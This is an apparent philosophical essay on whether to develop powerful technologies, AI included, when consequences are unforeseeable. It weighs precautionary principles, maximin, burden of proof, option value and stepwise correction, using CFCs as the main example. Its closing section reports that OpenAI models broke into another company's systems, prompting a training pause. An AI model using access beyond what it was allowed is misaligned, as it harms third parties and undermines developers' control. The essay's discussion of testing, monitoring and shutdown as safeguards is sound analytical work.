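The empirical premise covers every pair of acts, so critics try to show that it would force people to suspend judgement about ordinary choices too. Someone eating a sandwich can't list every possible outcome either, yet nobody suspends judgement about lunch. DiGiovanni answers that people understand how sandwiches affect the person who eats them and have a long record of eating them safely. Any reasonable way of filling in the details therefore leads to the same conclusion about whether lunch will be good for that person. He thinks the far future differs from this case in degree, but by enough to change the answer.

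If the difference is one of degree, there should be a point where comparisons stop being justified. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), suggests looking for that point by starting with an easy case, such as a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, and adding realistic complications one at a time. DiGiovanni's argument requires that comparisons stop being justified before the case becomes as complicated as any choice people actually face. Buhler shows that this premise needs more support than it has had, but does not claim to have found a real choice in which a comparison is justified.

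*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. People may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them. In this model, they can estimate how much they are probably missing and deliberate until the chance of missing something important is small enough. The model describes many industrial accidents well and applies to any harm an engineer could have deduced with more time, but it does not apply to chlorofluorocarbons in 1930, when the relevant chemical facts were not yet known.

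The empirical premise is most plausible for transformative technology, because such technology is expected to change the conditions under which people gathered their evidence and there are weighty considerations on both sides. Someone who rejects the premise for bed nets or career choices could still accept it for the decision to build AI systems that do most scientific research. The argument for suspending judgement is much weaker for a slightly better refrigerator with a well-understood coolant.

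### If total consequences cannot decide

If the argument succeeds for a technology, its total consequences justify neither developing it nor holding back. This supports premise 3 of the argument against developing powerful technology, that large unforeseeable consequences leave us no good reason to expect the total consequences to be acceptable. But holding back then also fails the requirement in premise 2, so critics cannot use the argument to favour holding back.

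DiGiovanni argues that a measure meant to prevent a disaster may have other effects, and that we can't tell whether its total consequences are better than those of doing nothing. He applies this to work on AI safety as much as to work on AI itself. If he is right, developers could no longer appeal to centuries of future prosperity. Critics could still say that human extinction would be terrible, but they couldn't claim to know that a measure meant to prevent it would do more good than harm overall.

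Some acts would still be wrong. DiGiovanni mentions rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion, which can guide people who have no idea about total consequences. A company that hides bad test results does wrong whatever happens a thousand years later. People also have duties to those they expose to danger, and reasons to keep promises and to care for patients who are ill now. Many of these reasons are more relevant to how to develop a technology than to whether to develop it. They can also conflict, as when compassion for patients is a reason to release a treatment quickly but its developer has promised to test it thoroughly.

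Some people would prefer to ignore the problem. They say that if the argument is right, total consequences give no reason to do anything in particular, so we may as well act as if it were wrong. Toby Crisford, in *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), calls this a very natural response but finds some of DiGiovanni's objections to it convincing. If other moral reasons exist, and total consequences give no reason to prefer any action, the argument seems to be a good reason to follow them instead.

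The response works best when the other reasons don't favor any option either, because a developer then loses nothing by following a best guess. It works badly when following a best guess about the far future would require deceiving the public or endangering people without their consent. Those acts are wrong on ordinary moral grounds whether or not DiGiovanni is right, and a developer would need much more than a guess to justify them.

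## Precaution, worst cases and the burden of proof

Some philosophers and regulators think that when nobody can calculate the total consequences of a powerful technology, this ignorance is itself a reason for restraint, or at least that whoever wants to go ahead should have to show that the technology is safe. This would help the argument against development based on unforeseeable consequences, which otherwise seems to rule out holding back as well as building.

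### Jonas on power and foresight

Hans Jonas (1973), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that modern technology has changed what people are responsible for. Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, began with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human beings for crossing the sea, ploughing the earth and snaring birds. None of this does the earth or the sea any lasting damage. For most of history people could affect only those near them, so ethics told them how to treat their neighbours and did not blame them for remote effects of well-meant acts. Jonas thought this was no longer enough:

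1. People are responsible for whatever they have the power to damage.
2. Modern technology gives them power over the whole living world and over people far in the future. Its effects accumulate, and many are irreversible.
3. Using such power responsibly requires knowledge on the same scale.
4. Therefore people have a duty to find out what their technology will do, and ignorance is no longer an alibi.

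Jonas admitted that nobody can fully carry out this duty, because the ability to predict lags behind the ability to act. This is awkward because people are normally obliged to do only what they can, and Dupuy and Grinbaum treat it as the central puzzle in Jonas's ethics. Jonas answered that recognising one's ignorance is part of the duty, and should lead people to limit how they use their power.

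The duty applies most clearly to people who have reason to think their technology is powerful. A chemist in 1930 did not suspect that a refrigerator coolant could alter the upper atmosphere, but the head of an AI company who tells investors that the product will transform society can hardly claim not to have suspected large effects.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas added a rule for choosing between forecasts. When the stakes are high enough and knowledge is poor, people should give "the prophecy of doom" priority over the prophecy of bliss. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) traces the rule to the axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. No one is entitled to risk everyone's life, though a person may risk their own for a great reward. Jonas offered the axiom without proof at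 that point in the book, but most people would probably accept the part about existence.

The part about humanity's essence is much harder to apply. Jonas worried about biotechnology that would distort what he called the image of man, but people disagree about whether a lifespan of 150 years would distort it or improve it. He thought fear could help them decide, because we often learn what we value by imagining its loss. But many people also recoiled from the first heart transplants, so that reaction alone can't settle the question.

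Jonas's rule might also lead people to false beliefs. If a regulator counts evidence of harm at full weight and evidence of safety at half, its beliefs will become steadily less accurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports this criticism, along with the reply that regulators, unlike scientists, aim to prevent harm and not just to find the truth. A regulator can pursue that aim without distorting the evidence if it estimates the chance of disaster as honestly as possible and then refuses to accept even a small one.

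Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that for Jonas the mere possibility of the worst is enough to justify precaution. Taken literally, this rule would let anyone with a frightening story stop anything, including measures against some other disaster. For example, a ban on AI research might conceivably prevent a discovery that would save humanity from a plague. Jonas's rule therefore needs some test of which prophecies to take seriously.

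### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of proof of harm does not justify failing to protect against grave harm. Many people credit Jonas with the idea, though he never used the name. Guillaume points out that the principle assumes that research will reduce uncertainty, so that officials can adjust their measures later, whereas Jonas expected the uncertainty to remain.

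The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the declaration that governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. A well-known strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a third version, for catastrophes only, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006).

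| Version | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | There is a threat of serious or irreversible damage | Governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Strong (Wingspread) | An activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment | People should take precautions even if cause and effect are not fully established, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
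| Catastrophe-only (Sunstein) | A catastrophic outcome is possible | People should take special precautions against the worst case |

The weak version only bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait, so they can still wait for other reasons. As the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes, the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein gives three grounds for a version limited to catastrophes: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from a catastrophe, politicians put off measures with immediate burdens and much later benefits, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he adds a separate principle for irreversible harm, under which regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

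Chlorofluorocarbons are a good test because their effects were unknown in 1930 and partly known by 1974. In 1930 the weak version would have required nothing, since nobody knew of a threat. The catastrophe-only version would have required nothing either, unless "possible" includes catastrophes that nobody has imagined, in which case it applies to every new product. The Wingspread wording covers activities that raise threats, so on a narrow reading it too would have allowed the new coolants. On a broader reading, the manufacturer would have had to prove them safe before selling them. It could have shown that they didn't burn or poison people, but not that they were free of harms still unknown to science.

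All three versions would have applied in 1974, after Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis. The weak version would have supported cheap measures, such as replacing spray cans with pumps. The catastrophe-only version would have supported more, because losing much of the ozone layer would endanger life everywhere. The strong version would have required manufacturers to prove that their product was harmless or stop selling it. Any of them might have led to an international agreement before 1987.

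So a rule that waits for a recognised threat can help with early warnings but not with harm that is still unforeseeable. Only the broad reading of the strong version covers such harm, and it covers everything else too.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version gives no guidance at all:

1. The strong version forbids any step that might endanger health or the environment, unless somebody has shown that the step is safe.
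2. In the cases that matter, every available step might do so, including regulation and doing nothing.
3. Therefore the strong version forbids every step.

In 1930, for example, the rule would have forbidden both selling chlorofluorocarbons and withholding them, since withholding them would have left people with poisonous coolants or spoiled food. Sunstein thinks people miss this for psychological reasons. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value, they imagine that nature is benign, and they look at one danger at a time. They readily see the danger of a new chemical but can easily overlook the food poisoning it would have prevented.

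The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) that the problem comes from applying the rule without specifying its terms. A usable version must specify how much evidence of harm triggers it, how serious the harm must be and what response is required. Steel also requires the response to be proportionate, which involves tests of consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle would not forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

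Suppose the rule in 1974 is to stop any activity if scientists have described a plausible way it would do serious harm. The rule counts against using chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans. It doesn't count against banning the cans, because nobody has described a plausible way that switching to roll-on deodorant would do serious harm. An immediate ban on refrigeration fails the test of consistency because spoiled food and vaccines kill people, so the rule counts against the ban too. Steel's rule therefore supports banning the spray cans but not an immediate ban on refrigeration.

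Steel's answer to Sunstein is good, but it requires evidence of a particular harm. If regulators lowered that standard enough to include harms nobody had thought of, they would have as much reason to suspect each ban as the product, and the paralysis would return. Steel shows how to be consistently cautious about suspected harms, but his rule does not cover unforeseeable ones.

In a second reply, *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs accepts the broad reading but argues that it assigns the burden of proof rather than imposing a ban. Firms must research the risks before anyone is hurt, but they don't have to remove all risk, and officials may still weigh one danger against another. The American review that kept thalidomide off the market worked much like this. The same system also delays good drugs, and Sunstein's point about overlooked dangers applies to the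 patients who die waiting for one, because they are much harder to identify than children with malformations.

### Worst-case reasoning under stated conditions

Another way to make precaution exact is to use *maximin*, the rule in decision theory of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, not probabilities, but as a general rule it is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields 15 units if things go well and 5 if they go badly, while another yields 7 if they go well and 6 if they go badly. Someone following maximin would choose the second, giving up 8 units in the good case to gain 1 in the bad case, even if the good case were 99 percent likely.

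The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold, three of which he took from John Rawls:

- People can't know how likely the outcomes are, or can estimate it only very unreliably.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee them.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

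Spray cans that used CFCs met all four conditions in 1974. Nobody could say how likely serious ozone loss was, a spray is only slightly more convenient than a pump, the possible harm was unacceptable, and chemists had described how it would happen. Refrigeration fails the second condition because people care a great deal about it. Governments acted on sprays first. The United States banned them in 1978, while refrigerators continued to use CFCs for years afterwards.

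Advanced AI is a harder case. A person who expects it to cure Alzheimer's disease cares very much about gains above the minimum, so the second condition fails. Someone who favours stopping can answer that no cure could make up for the end of humanity. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition in roughly this way, as a claim that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. But then the argument depends on Jonas's axiom, and on whether building AI makes extinction more likely than waiting does. Gardiner's rule doesn't help with unforeseeable harm either. In 1930 its fourth condition would have excluded ozone loss, because nobody had described it.

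Even when people know all the possible outcomes, the cautious choice isn't always obvious. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and nobody understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Losing the lake has a value of −12, and the harm to the animals has a value of −5.

| | The iron would save the lake | The lake would recover anyway | The lake would die anyway |
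|---|---|---|---|
| Add the iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best available in the same column. Adding the iron falls short of that best result by at most 5 units, while doing nothing can fall short by 7, so adding the iron is the better choice under this rule. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, and therefore prefers maximin. Others prefer minimax regret because it takes lost benefits into account.

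Martin Peterson claimed in 2006 that the precautionary principle contradicts other reasonable requirements on rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* replies that he misstated the principle, and conjectures that a coherent decision rule is possible. The conjecture seems plausible for versions of the principle with conditions as definite as Gardiner's.

### When nobody can tell whether the principle applies

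Dupuy and Grinbaum think more careful wording will not fix the precautionary principle. They examine France's 1995 Barnier law, which calls for "effective and proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible damage at an acceptable cost. They question how anyone could judge whether damage is grave, or which response would be proportionate, without knowing what the damage would be.

Their deeper objection is that the law starts from an absence of certainty, so officials can apply it only if they know they are uncertain. Standard theories of knowledge sometimes assume that people who don't know something at least know that they don't know it. This assumption fails when people are unaware of a possibility. The chemists of 1930 had no doubts about ozone because the question had never occurred to them, so they could have agreed with the Barnier law and still concluded that it did not apply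 to them.

People can always be sure they are missing something, but if that is enough to meet the condition, every choice meets it and Sunstein's objection returns. Dupuy and Grinbaum are right that no rule triggered by recognised uncertainty can deal with unawareness. They go too far if they mean that such rules are useless, because the rules can still help with the uncertainty people do recognise, just as a smoke alarm is worth having even though it doesn't detect gas.

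Precautionary rules can also be hard to apply when people can name the harm. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) asks how to treat AI systems that might be able to suffer. We could cause suffering on an industrial scale if we wrongly assume that they can't, and we would waste resources that people and animals need if we wrongly assume that they can. A precautionary rule would protect any system whose probability of being sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences, is above some threshold. McClelland objects that nobody can estimate the probability well enough to tell whether a system is above the threshold. A ban on systems whose consciousness is uncertain has a similar problem, because experts disagree about which cases are uncertain.

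McClelland suggests that researchers could ask whether an AI has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is easier than asking whether it is conscious. Similarly, we can conclude that sharks don't experience colour without deciding whether they are conscious, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. Developers should then avoid building systems that have such states. McClelland says that if this holds back useful AI, critics of the policy must show that progress requires those states.

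This is an improvement where it works, because ordinary research can make progress on the easier question. But developers train a model without deciding whether it will have such states, and find out afterwards, if they can find out at all. McClelland cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reports "functional emotions", and leaves open whether these are states of the relevant kind. If they are, developers may already have broken the rule without knowing it.

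### Predicting a disaster in order to prevent it

Dupuy and Grinbaum base their own proposal on the fact that public predictions change what people do. They reject methods that treat the future as a set of possible paths that the forecaster views from outside, because the forecaster is part of the society that will react to the forecast. They also think people often know a catastrophe is coming and still don't believe it. One reason may be that communities tend to recognise a danger only when they think they can do something about it.

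Their remedy is for society to keep revising a picture of the future that is repulsive enough to make people act and credible enough for them to take seriously. People should treat the catastrophe in this picture as already fixed in the future, and by doing so prevent it. Jonas had a similar purpose. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*. He thought it very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly.

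Taken literally, this is incoherent. Nothing can prevent a catastrophe that is certain, so there is no reason to try, and if people do prevent it, it was never certain. Suppose that announcing disaster always leads people to avert it, while announcing safety makes them careless enough to cause it. Then whichever one a forecaster announces will be false.

Stating the forecast as a probability removes the contradiction. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 30 percent if nobody worried, and public concern lowers it by half the announced figure. A forecast of zero leaves the chance at 30 percent, and a forecast of 30 percent reduces it to 15. A forecast of 20 percent produces a 20 percent chance, so it remains true after everyone has heard it. Economists proved in 1954 that at least one such forecast exists whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Dupuy and Grinbaum also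 look for a self-confirming point, and give the catastrophe a "vanishing but non-zero" weight. But they deny that the weight is a probability, so it is hard to see how a government could use it to decide how much to spend.

The example also shows why forecasters might be tempted to exaggerate. A forecaster who announced 60 percent would bring the chance down to zero, so the most useful forecast is a false one. Jonas himself raised the possibility that rulers might need a "noble lie" to save the environment, though Dinneen reads the remark as part of the warning and not as a plan. Exaggeration is dishonest, and it stops working once people notice it. Before the year 2000, organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented, while others said that the repairs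 had worked. Both views had some evidence behind them, and the first was supported by the fact that countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures.

The proposal makes more sense as advice to stay alert. Dupuy and Grinbaum quote the head of London's police, who said in 2004 that a terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it did not. These claims are consistent if he meant that some attack would probably succeed eventually, but that officers could stop any particular one. If each of 100 attempts has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. A city can survive a successful attack, but it is still worth trying to prevent every one.

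The proposal helps less with unawareness, the problem on which Dupuy and Grinbaum thought the precautionary principle failed. A credible picture of a catastrophe has to show a specific catastrophe. In 1930 nobody could have pictured a hole in the ozone layer, and a picture of some other disaster might have led people to look for the wrong danger.

### The proactionary principle

In 2004 the philosopher Max More, a leading advocate of using technology to enhance humans, proposed the opposite rule. His *proactionary principle* is based on the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to justify doing so with the best available science instead of public alarm, and count the benefits that the restriction would prevent. Any measure should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

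More argues mainly that people learn what a technology does largely by using it, so a rule that requires this knowledge before use cuts off its main source. The sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipinska went further in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They regard taking large risks as central to being human, and want governments to encourage people to take such risks and to compensate those who are harmed as a result.

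The argument from learning is a good one when mistakes are small and visible. But nobody would be left to learn from an experiment that ended humanity. Other harms are discovered late. People learned what chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer only after manufacturers had released them around the world. Fuller and Lipinska's appeal to risk-taking fits a volunteer who tries a new implant, but most of the people whom a transformative technology would endanger haven't volunteered.

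More's rule has the same fault as strong precaution. It requires critics to demonstrate a harm before anyone restricts a technology, while strong precaution requires developers to demonstrate the harm's absence. Neither side can do this when the harm is unforeseeable, so whoever bears the burden of proof always loses, regardless of the evidence about the technology.

### Who should have to show what?

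The burden of proof involves two questions: who has to do the research, and who gets their way if the research is inconclusive. The first is fairly easy to answer. Developers have the product, the data and the expected profits, so it is reasonable to make them investigate, as long as outsiders can check their work.

The second approach sets the burden of proof by how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that approving a harmful technology would lose 900 units of value, and rejecting a harmless one would lose 100. If *p* is the probability that the technology is harmful, approval has an expected loss of 900*p* and rejection has one of 100(1 − *p*). Approval is better only if *p* is below 10 percent, so the developer has to show that harm is fairly unlikely. If the two losses were equal, the developer would only have to show that harm was less likely than not. If approval could lose a million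 units, *p* would have to be below about 1 in 10,000. Nobody bears a heavy burden simply for being a developer or a critic. A developer would need only modest evidence of safety for a better refrigerator, but extraordinary evidence for a machine that might end humanity.

The calculation still requires a value for *p*, which nobody can supply for harms that nobody has described. But developers can provide evidence that bears on many such harms at once. A chemical company can prove that its product breaks down within weeks, which limits every slow, worldwide harm it might do, including those no chemist has thought of. An AI developer can let outside testers try to make a model misbehave, and can show that it would notice serious trouble and could shut the model down. This evidence doesn't prove safety, but it shows that the developer has looked carefully and ruled out several ways a disaster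 could happen, which is about as much as anyone can ask when the harm is unspecified. A developer who can't show this much has not met the burden of proof, whatever the promised benefits.

A recent argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can deal with all kinds of problems as flexibly as people can, shows how a burden can become impossible to meet. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, another paper from August, questions whether general intelligence helps a species to survive:

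1. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself, whereas horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence.
2. The danger comes from general intelligence itself, because the ability to change the world outruns the ability to predict the results.
3. So even an AGI that shared human values might endanger itself and us.
4. Therefore those who want to build it should have to show that the risks are manageable.

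The comparison in premise 1 is not quite fair, because horseshoe crabs are a whole group of species, nearly all of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is one species. Klotz acknowledges that looking at surviving lineages introduces a bias. Premise 2 does not depend on this comparison, and it is close to what Jonas said about power and prediction.

Klotz bases the conclusion on what he calls the strongest formulation of the precautionary principle, but his wording is essentially that of the Rio Declaration, which rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay and doesn't assign the burden of proof. To assign it, he needs the Wingspread version, with its difficulties. He says he isn't calling for a ban, but he also thinks another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to count as evidence for the long-term value of general intelligence. No developer could ever supply evidence of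 that kind, so requiring it would amount to a ban. Developers could, however, meet a strict requirement to contain a particular system and test it thoroughly.

### If others will build it anyway

Developers often answer calls for restraint by arguing that if one company stops, another will build the same thing, perhaps less carefully. In a classic example from 1973, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Judged only by its consequences, taking the job seems right. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the importance of George doing the work himself.

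Even judged by its consequences, the argument depends on facts that the people who use it seldom establish. Suppose that a rival working alone would build a dangerous system with a 10 percent chance of disaster. A more careful company could build one with a 6 percent chance, and if it joined in, it would have an even chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the overall chance of disaster falls to 8 percent and joining helps. But if competition makes both of them hurry, the careful company's chance might rise to 9 percent and the rival's to 14. The overall chance is then 11.5 percent, so the careful company has raised the risk by joining, even though it is still the safer of the two.

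When a rival is ready to build a technology, a developer can therefore fairly say that the alternative to building it is no longer a world without it. But the developer must then also show that the rival would succeed, that its own system would be safer, and that joining would not speed everyone up. Klotz adds that people who fear being left behind assume that what they would miss is worth having, which is one of the things in dispute.

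"Others will build it" can also be a self-fulfilling prediction. When several companies say it, each gives the others a reason to continue, and all of them can cite the resulting race as proof that they were right. If they would all prefer to slow down together, the argument supports an agreement to do so, with a way for each company to check that the others are complying. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons faced a similar problem, since a company that stopped alone would have lost customers to its competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, announced its support for international limits in 1986, and the Montreal Protocol followed a year later.

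## Proceeding in steps that can be corrected

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons could not have proved in 1930 that their gases were free of unknown harms, and the developer of a powerful AI system can't prove it now. But people seldom ask for such proof before trying something new. They try it on a small scale, watch what happens, and stop if it goes wrong. A developer could defend a powerful technology in the same way:

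1. A technology can be acceptable despite unforeseen harms if people can find those harms early and undo them cheaply.
2. A technology developed in small steps causes only harms that people can find early and undo cheaply.
3. Therefore developing a technology in small steps can be acceptable even if nobody can foresee its consequences.

If this argument works, premise 3 of the argument against developing powerful technology is false, because a developer could expect surprises and still have good reason to expect an acceptable result. Most people would grant premise 1. Premise 2 is true of only some technologies.

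### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge (1980) explained why people so often fail to correct a technology in time. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be, because they depend on how people come to use it. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but had little reason to. When the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed in the 1950s that car exhaust was causing smog in Los Angeles, the city had already grown up around the car.

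Collingridge thought people would never predict the social effects of technologies well enough, so he proposed keeping technologies easy to change. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover that it was a mistake and correct it, both quickly and cheaply. People can partly judge in advance how corrigible a decision will be. Engineers know roughly how long a power station takes to build and what it would cost to close, even though nobody can list all its effects.

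Collingridge found several causes of inflexibility in mature technologies:

- Entrenchment. Other technologies and habits have adapted to the technology, and people who profit from it defend it.
- Competition. A company or country that gives the technology up loses ground to its rivals.
- Lead time. A project takes so long to build that its owners learn of a mistake only after spending most of the money.
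- Scale. When the units are very large, there are few of them to learn from, and each mistake is expensive.

Suppose an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. It can order one large nuclear plant or build up to twenty 50-megawatt gas turbines, a few at a time. If demand stops growing after four years, the company can stop at the seven or eight turbines it has built, whereas a half-built nuclear plant would produce no electricity.

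The example also shows two limits of Collingridge's advice. Small units are more flexible but often cost more per megawatt. And even equipment that is easy to scrap can have lasting effects, since much of the carbon dioxide that gas turbines release stays in the air for centuries.

In a later book, *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge called his approach intelligent trial and error. He wanted many people to share the decisions, and technology to change slowly enough for them to learn as they went. He advised against any technology that people could not develop in this way.

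The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example, yet it has killed far fewer people than many feared. The article puts Chernobyl's toll at about 35 early deaths and 4,000 expected later ones, while pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. Reactors never became easy to change, but operators kept them fairly safe with backup systems, training and close monitoring. They could do this because there were few plants and almost everyone agreed they were dangerous.

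The dilemma is also mild when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists can measure the exhaust of a new engine. According to the article, people have struggled most with three kinds of risk: harms from a newly discovered mechanism, such as ozone loss; effects that depend heavily on how people respond; and risks from technologies too varied to define clearly, which it says include AI.

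### What it is worth to keep an option open

Economists can calculate the value of being able to change a decision later, which they call option value. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop wilderness that nobody could restore. They showed that making such a decision now has a drawback that is easy to overlook if people will know more later, because it gives up the chance to act on what they learn.

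Suppose a company can build a technology that has a 60 percent chance of being worth 100 units and a 40 percent chance of being worth −120. Once built, it is permanent. If the company waits a year, it loses a tenth of any later gain.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now, irrevocably | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−120) | 12 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 | 54 |
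| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.9 × 12 | 10.8 |
| Run a reversible trial that costs 5, takes a year and reveals the truth | 54 − 5 | 49 |

Waiting is worth 54 when it reveals whether the technology is good, because the company then builds only if it is. The option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, which is 54 − 10.8 = 43.2. A company that compared building now only with never building would choose 12 over 0 and build too soon. This is a mistake even for a company that doesn't mind taking risks.

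If each further year of waiting reduces the remaining gain by a tenth, the company still does slightly better by waiting as long as fifteen years to learn the truth than by building at once (0.9¹⁵ × 60 ≈ 12.4). This assumes that nobody else builds the technology first.

The trial is the best choice when the company can't otherwise learn whether the technology is harmful, and it doesn't have to detect every harmful technology. If it detects a harmful technology only half the time, the company builds a harmful one with probability 0.2, and the trial is worth 0.9 × (60 − 0.2 × 120) − 5 = 27.4. If it detects only one harmful technology in ten, it is worth about 10, which is less than building at once is worth. The trial also has to be reversible. If the full harm of 120 has already happened by the time the trial reveals it, the trial is worth only 54 − 48 − 5 = 1.

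People can use this method without describing the harm, which makes it attractive for unforeseeable consequences, but they have to estimate how likely a trial is to reveal the harm. A trial of chlorofluorocarbons in a thousand kitchens would have revealed nothing about the ozone layer, however long it lasted. The trial's option value would have been close to zero, although its sponsors would probably have thought it high.

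### Conditions for experimenting on the public

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is a social experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, because people learn many of its effects only through use. In "An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology" (2016) he therefore asks whether the experiment is acceptable, and not whether the consequences will be. He gives sixteen conditions, which he derives from four principles of medical ethics:

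- Avoiding harm. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks. The people in charge monitor the effects, contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, and are able and willing to adapt or stop. They scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible, avoid lock-in, and do not undermine society's resilience.
- Doing good. It is reasonable to expect benefits for society, and it is clear who is responsible for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment.
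- Respecting autonomy. The people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- Justice. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or benefit particularly from it. Hazards and benefits fall fairly, and those in charge reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it.

Most of these conditions concern how people organise the experiment, so a regulator can check them without predicting its outcome. For example, the regulator can find out whether anyone is monitoring a product and who has the authority to withdraw it.

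Engineers still need some foresight, because to contain a hazard they need some idea of how it might spread, and to monitor effects they have to decide what to measure. People also can't withdraw from the experiment when a technology changes the air, the labour market or the security of every computer. Van de Poel's requirement of democratic approval partly makes up for this, since giving each person a veto would stop nearly everything. But a majority can approve an experiment that mainly endangers a minority, or people in other countries, so the conditions of justice are needed as well.

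### When small steps work

Proceeding in steps works best when harm appears early, stays local and can be reversed. Commercial aviation comes close to meeting these conditions, even though crashes are irreversible. Airlines record small failures that hurt nobody, investigators study them, and the whole industry can fix a fault before it causes many accidents. Premise 2 of the stepwise argument fails in four main situations.

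The first danger is that a technology may spread widely before its harm appears. Suppose a product starts with 1,000 users, its use doubles every six months, and its harm takes five years to appear. When the first users fall ill, about a million people will already be using it. A slower launch would help only if it were slow compared with the time the harm takes to appear. An extra month of testing would do little to reveal a disease that takes decades to develop, as mesothelioma does.

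Even if people discover a harm quickly, they may be unable to reverse it, and stopping the cause is often much easier than undoing the effects. Governments ended most production of chlorofluorocarbons within about ten years of the Montreal Protocol, but the gases already in the air last for decades, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until the 2060s.

Once people depend on a technology, a step that is technically reversible becomes irreversible in practice, as with artificial fertiliser. Dependence can also build up through steps that each look harmless, as it did when the Skolt Sámi took up snowmobiles.

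Rivalry can stop people from correcting a mistake they have found, and it can also affect what they are willing to believe. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites fisheries research which found that political pressure pushes officials towards the more optimistic estimates when nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught.

Scientists have sometimes paused when they knew little about a danger but had strong control over the work. In the 1970s biologists suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. The feared disaster did not happen. The article attributes this control mainly to public funding and to a small community of researchers who knew one another. It also acknowledges that the evidence fits another explanation, in which the assessment was little more than a ritual and everyone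 was lucky.

### Pauses and staged release at AI companies

AI companies already try to proceed in steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, defines thresholds of dangerous ability. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

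On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down model development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and an upcoming model seemed likely to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety.

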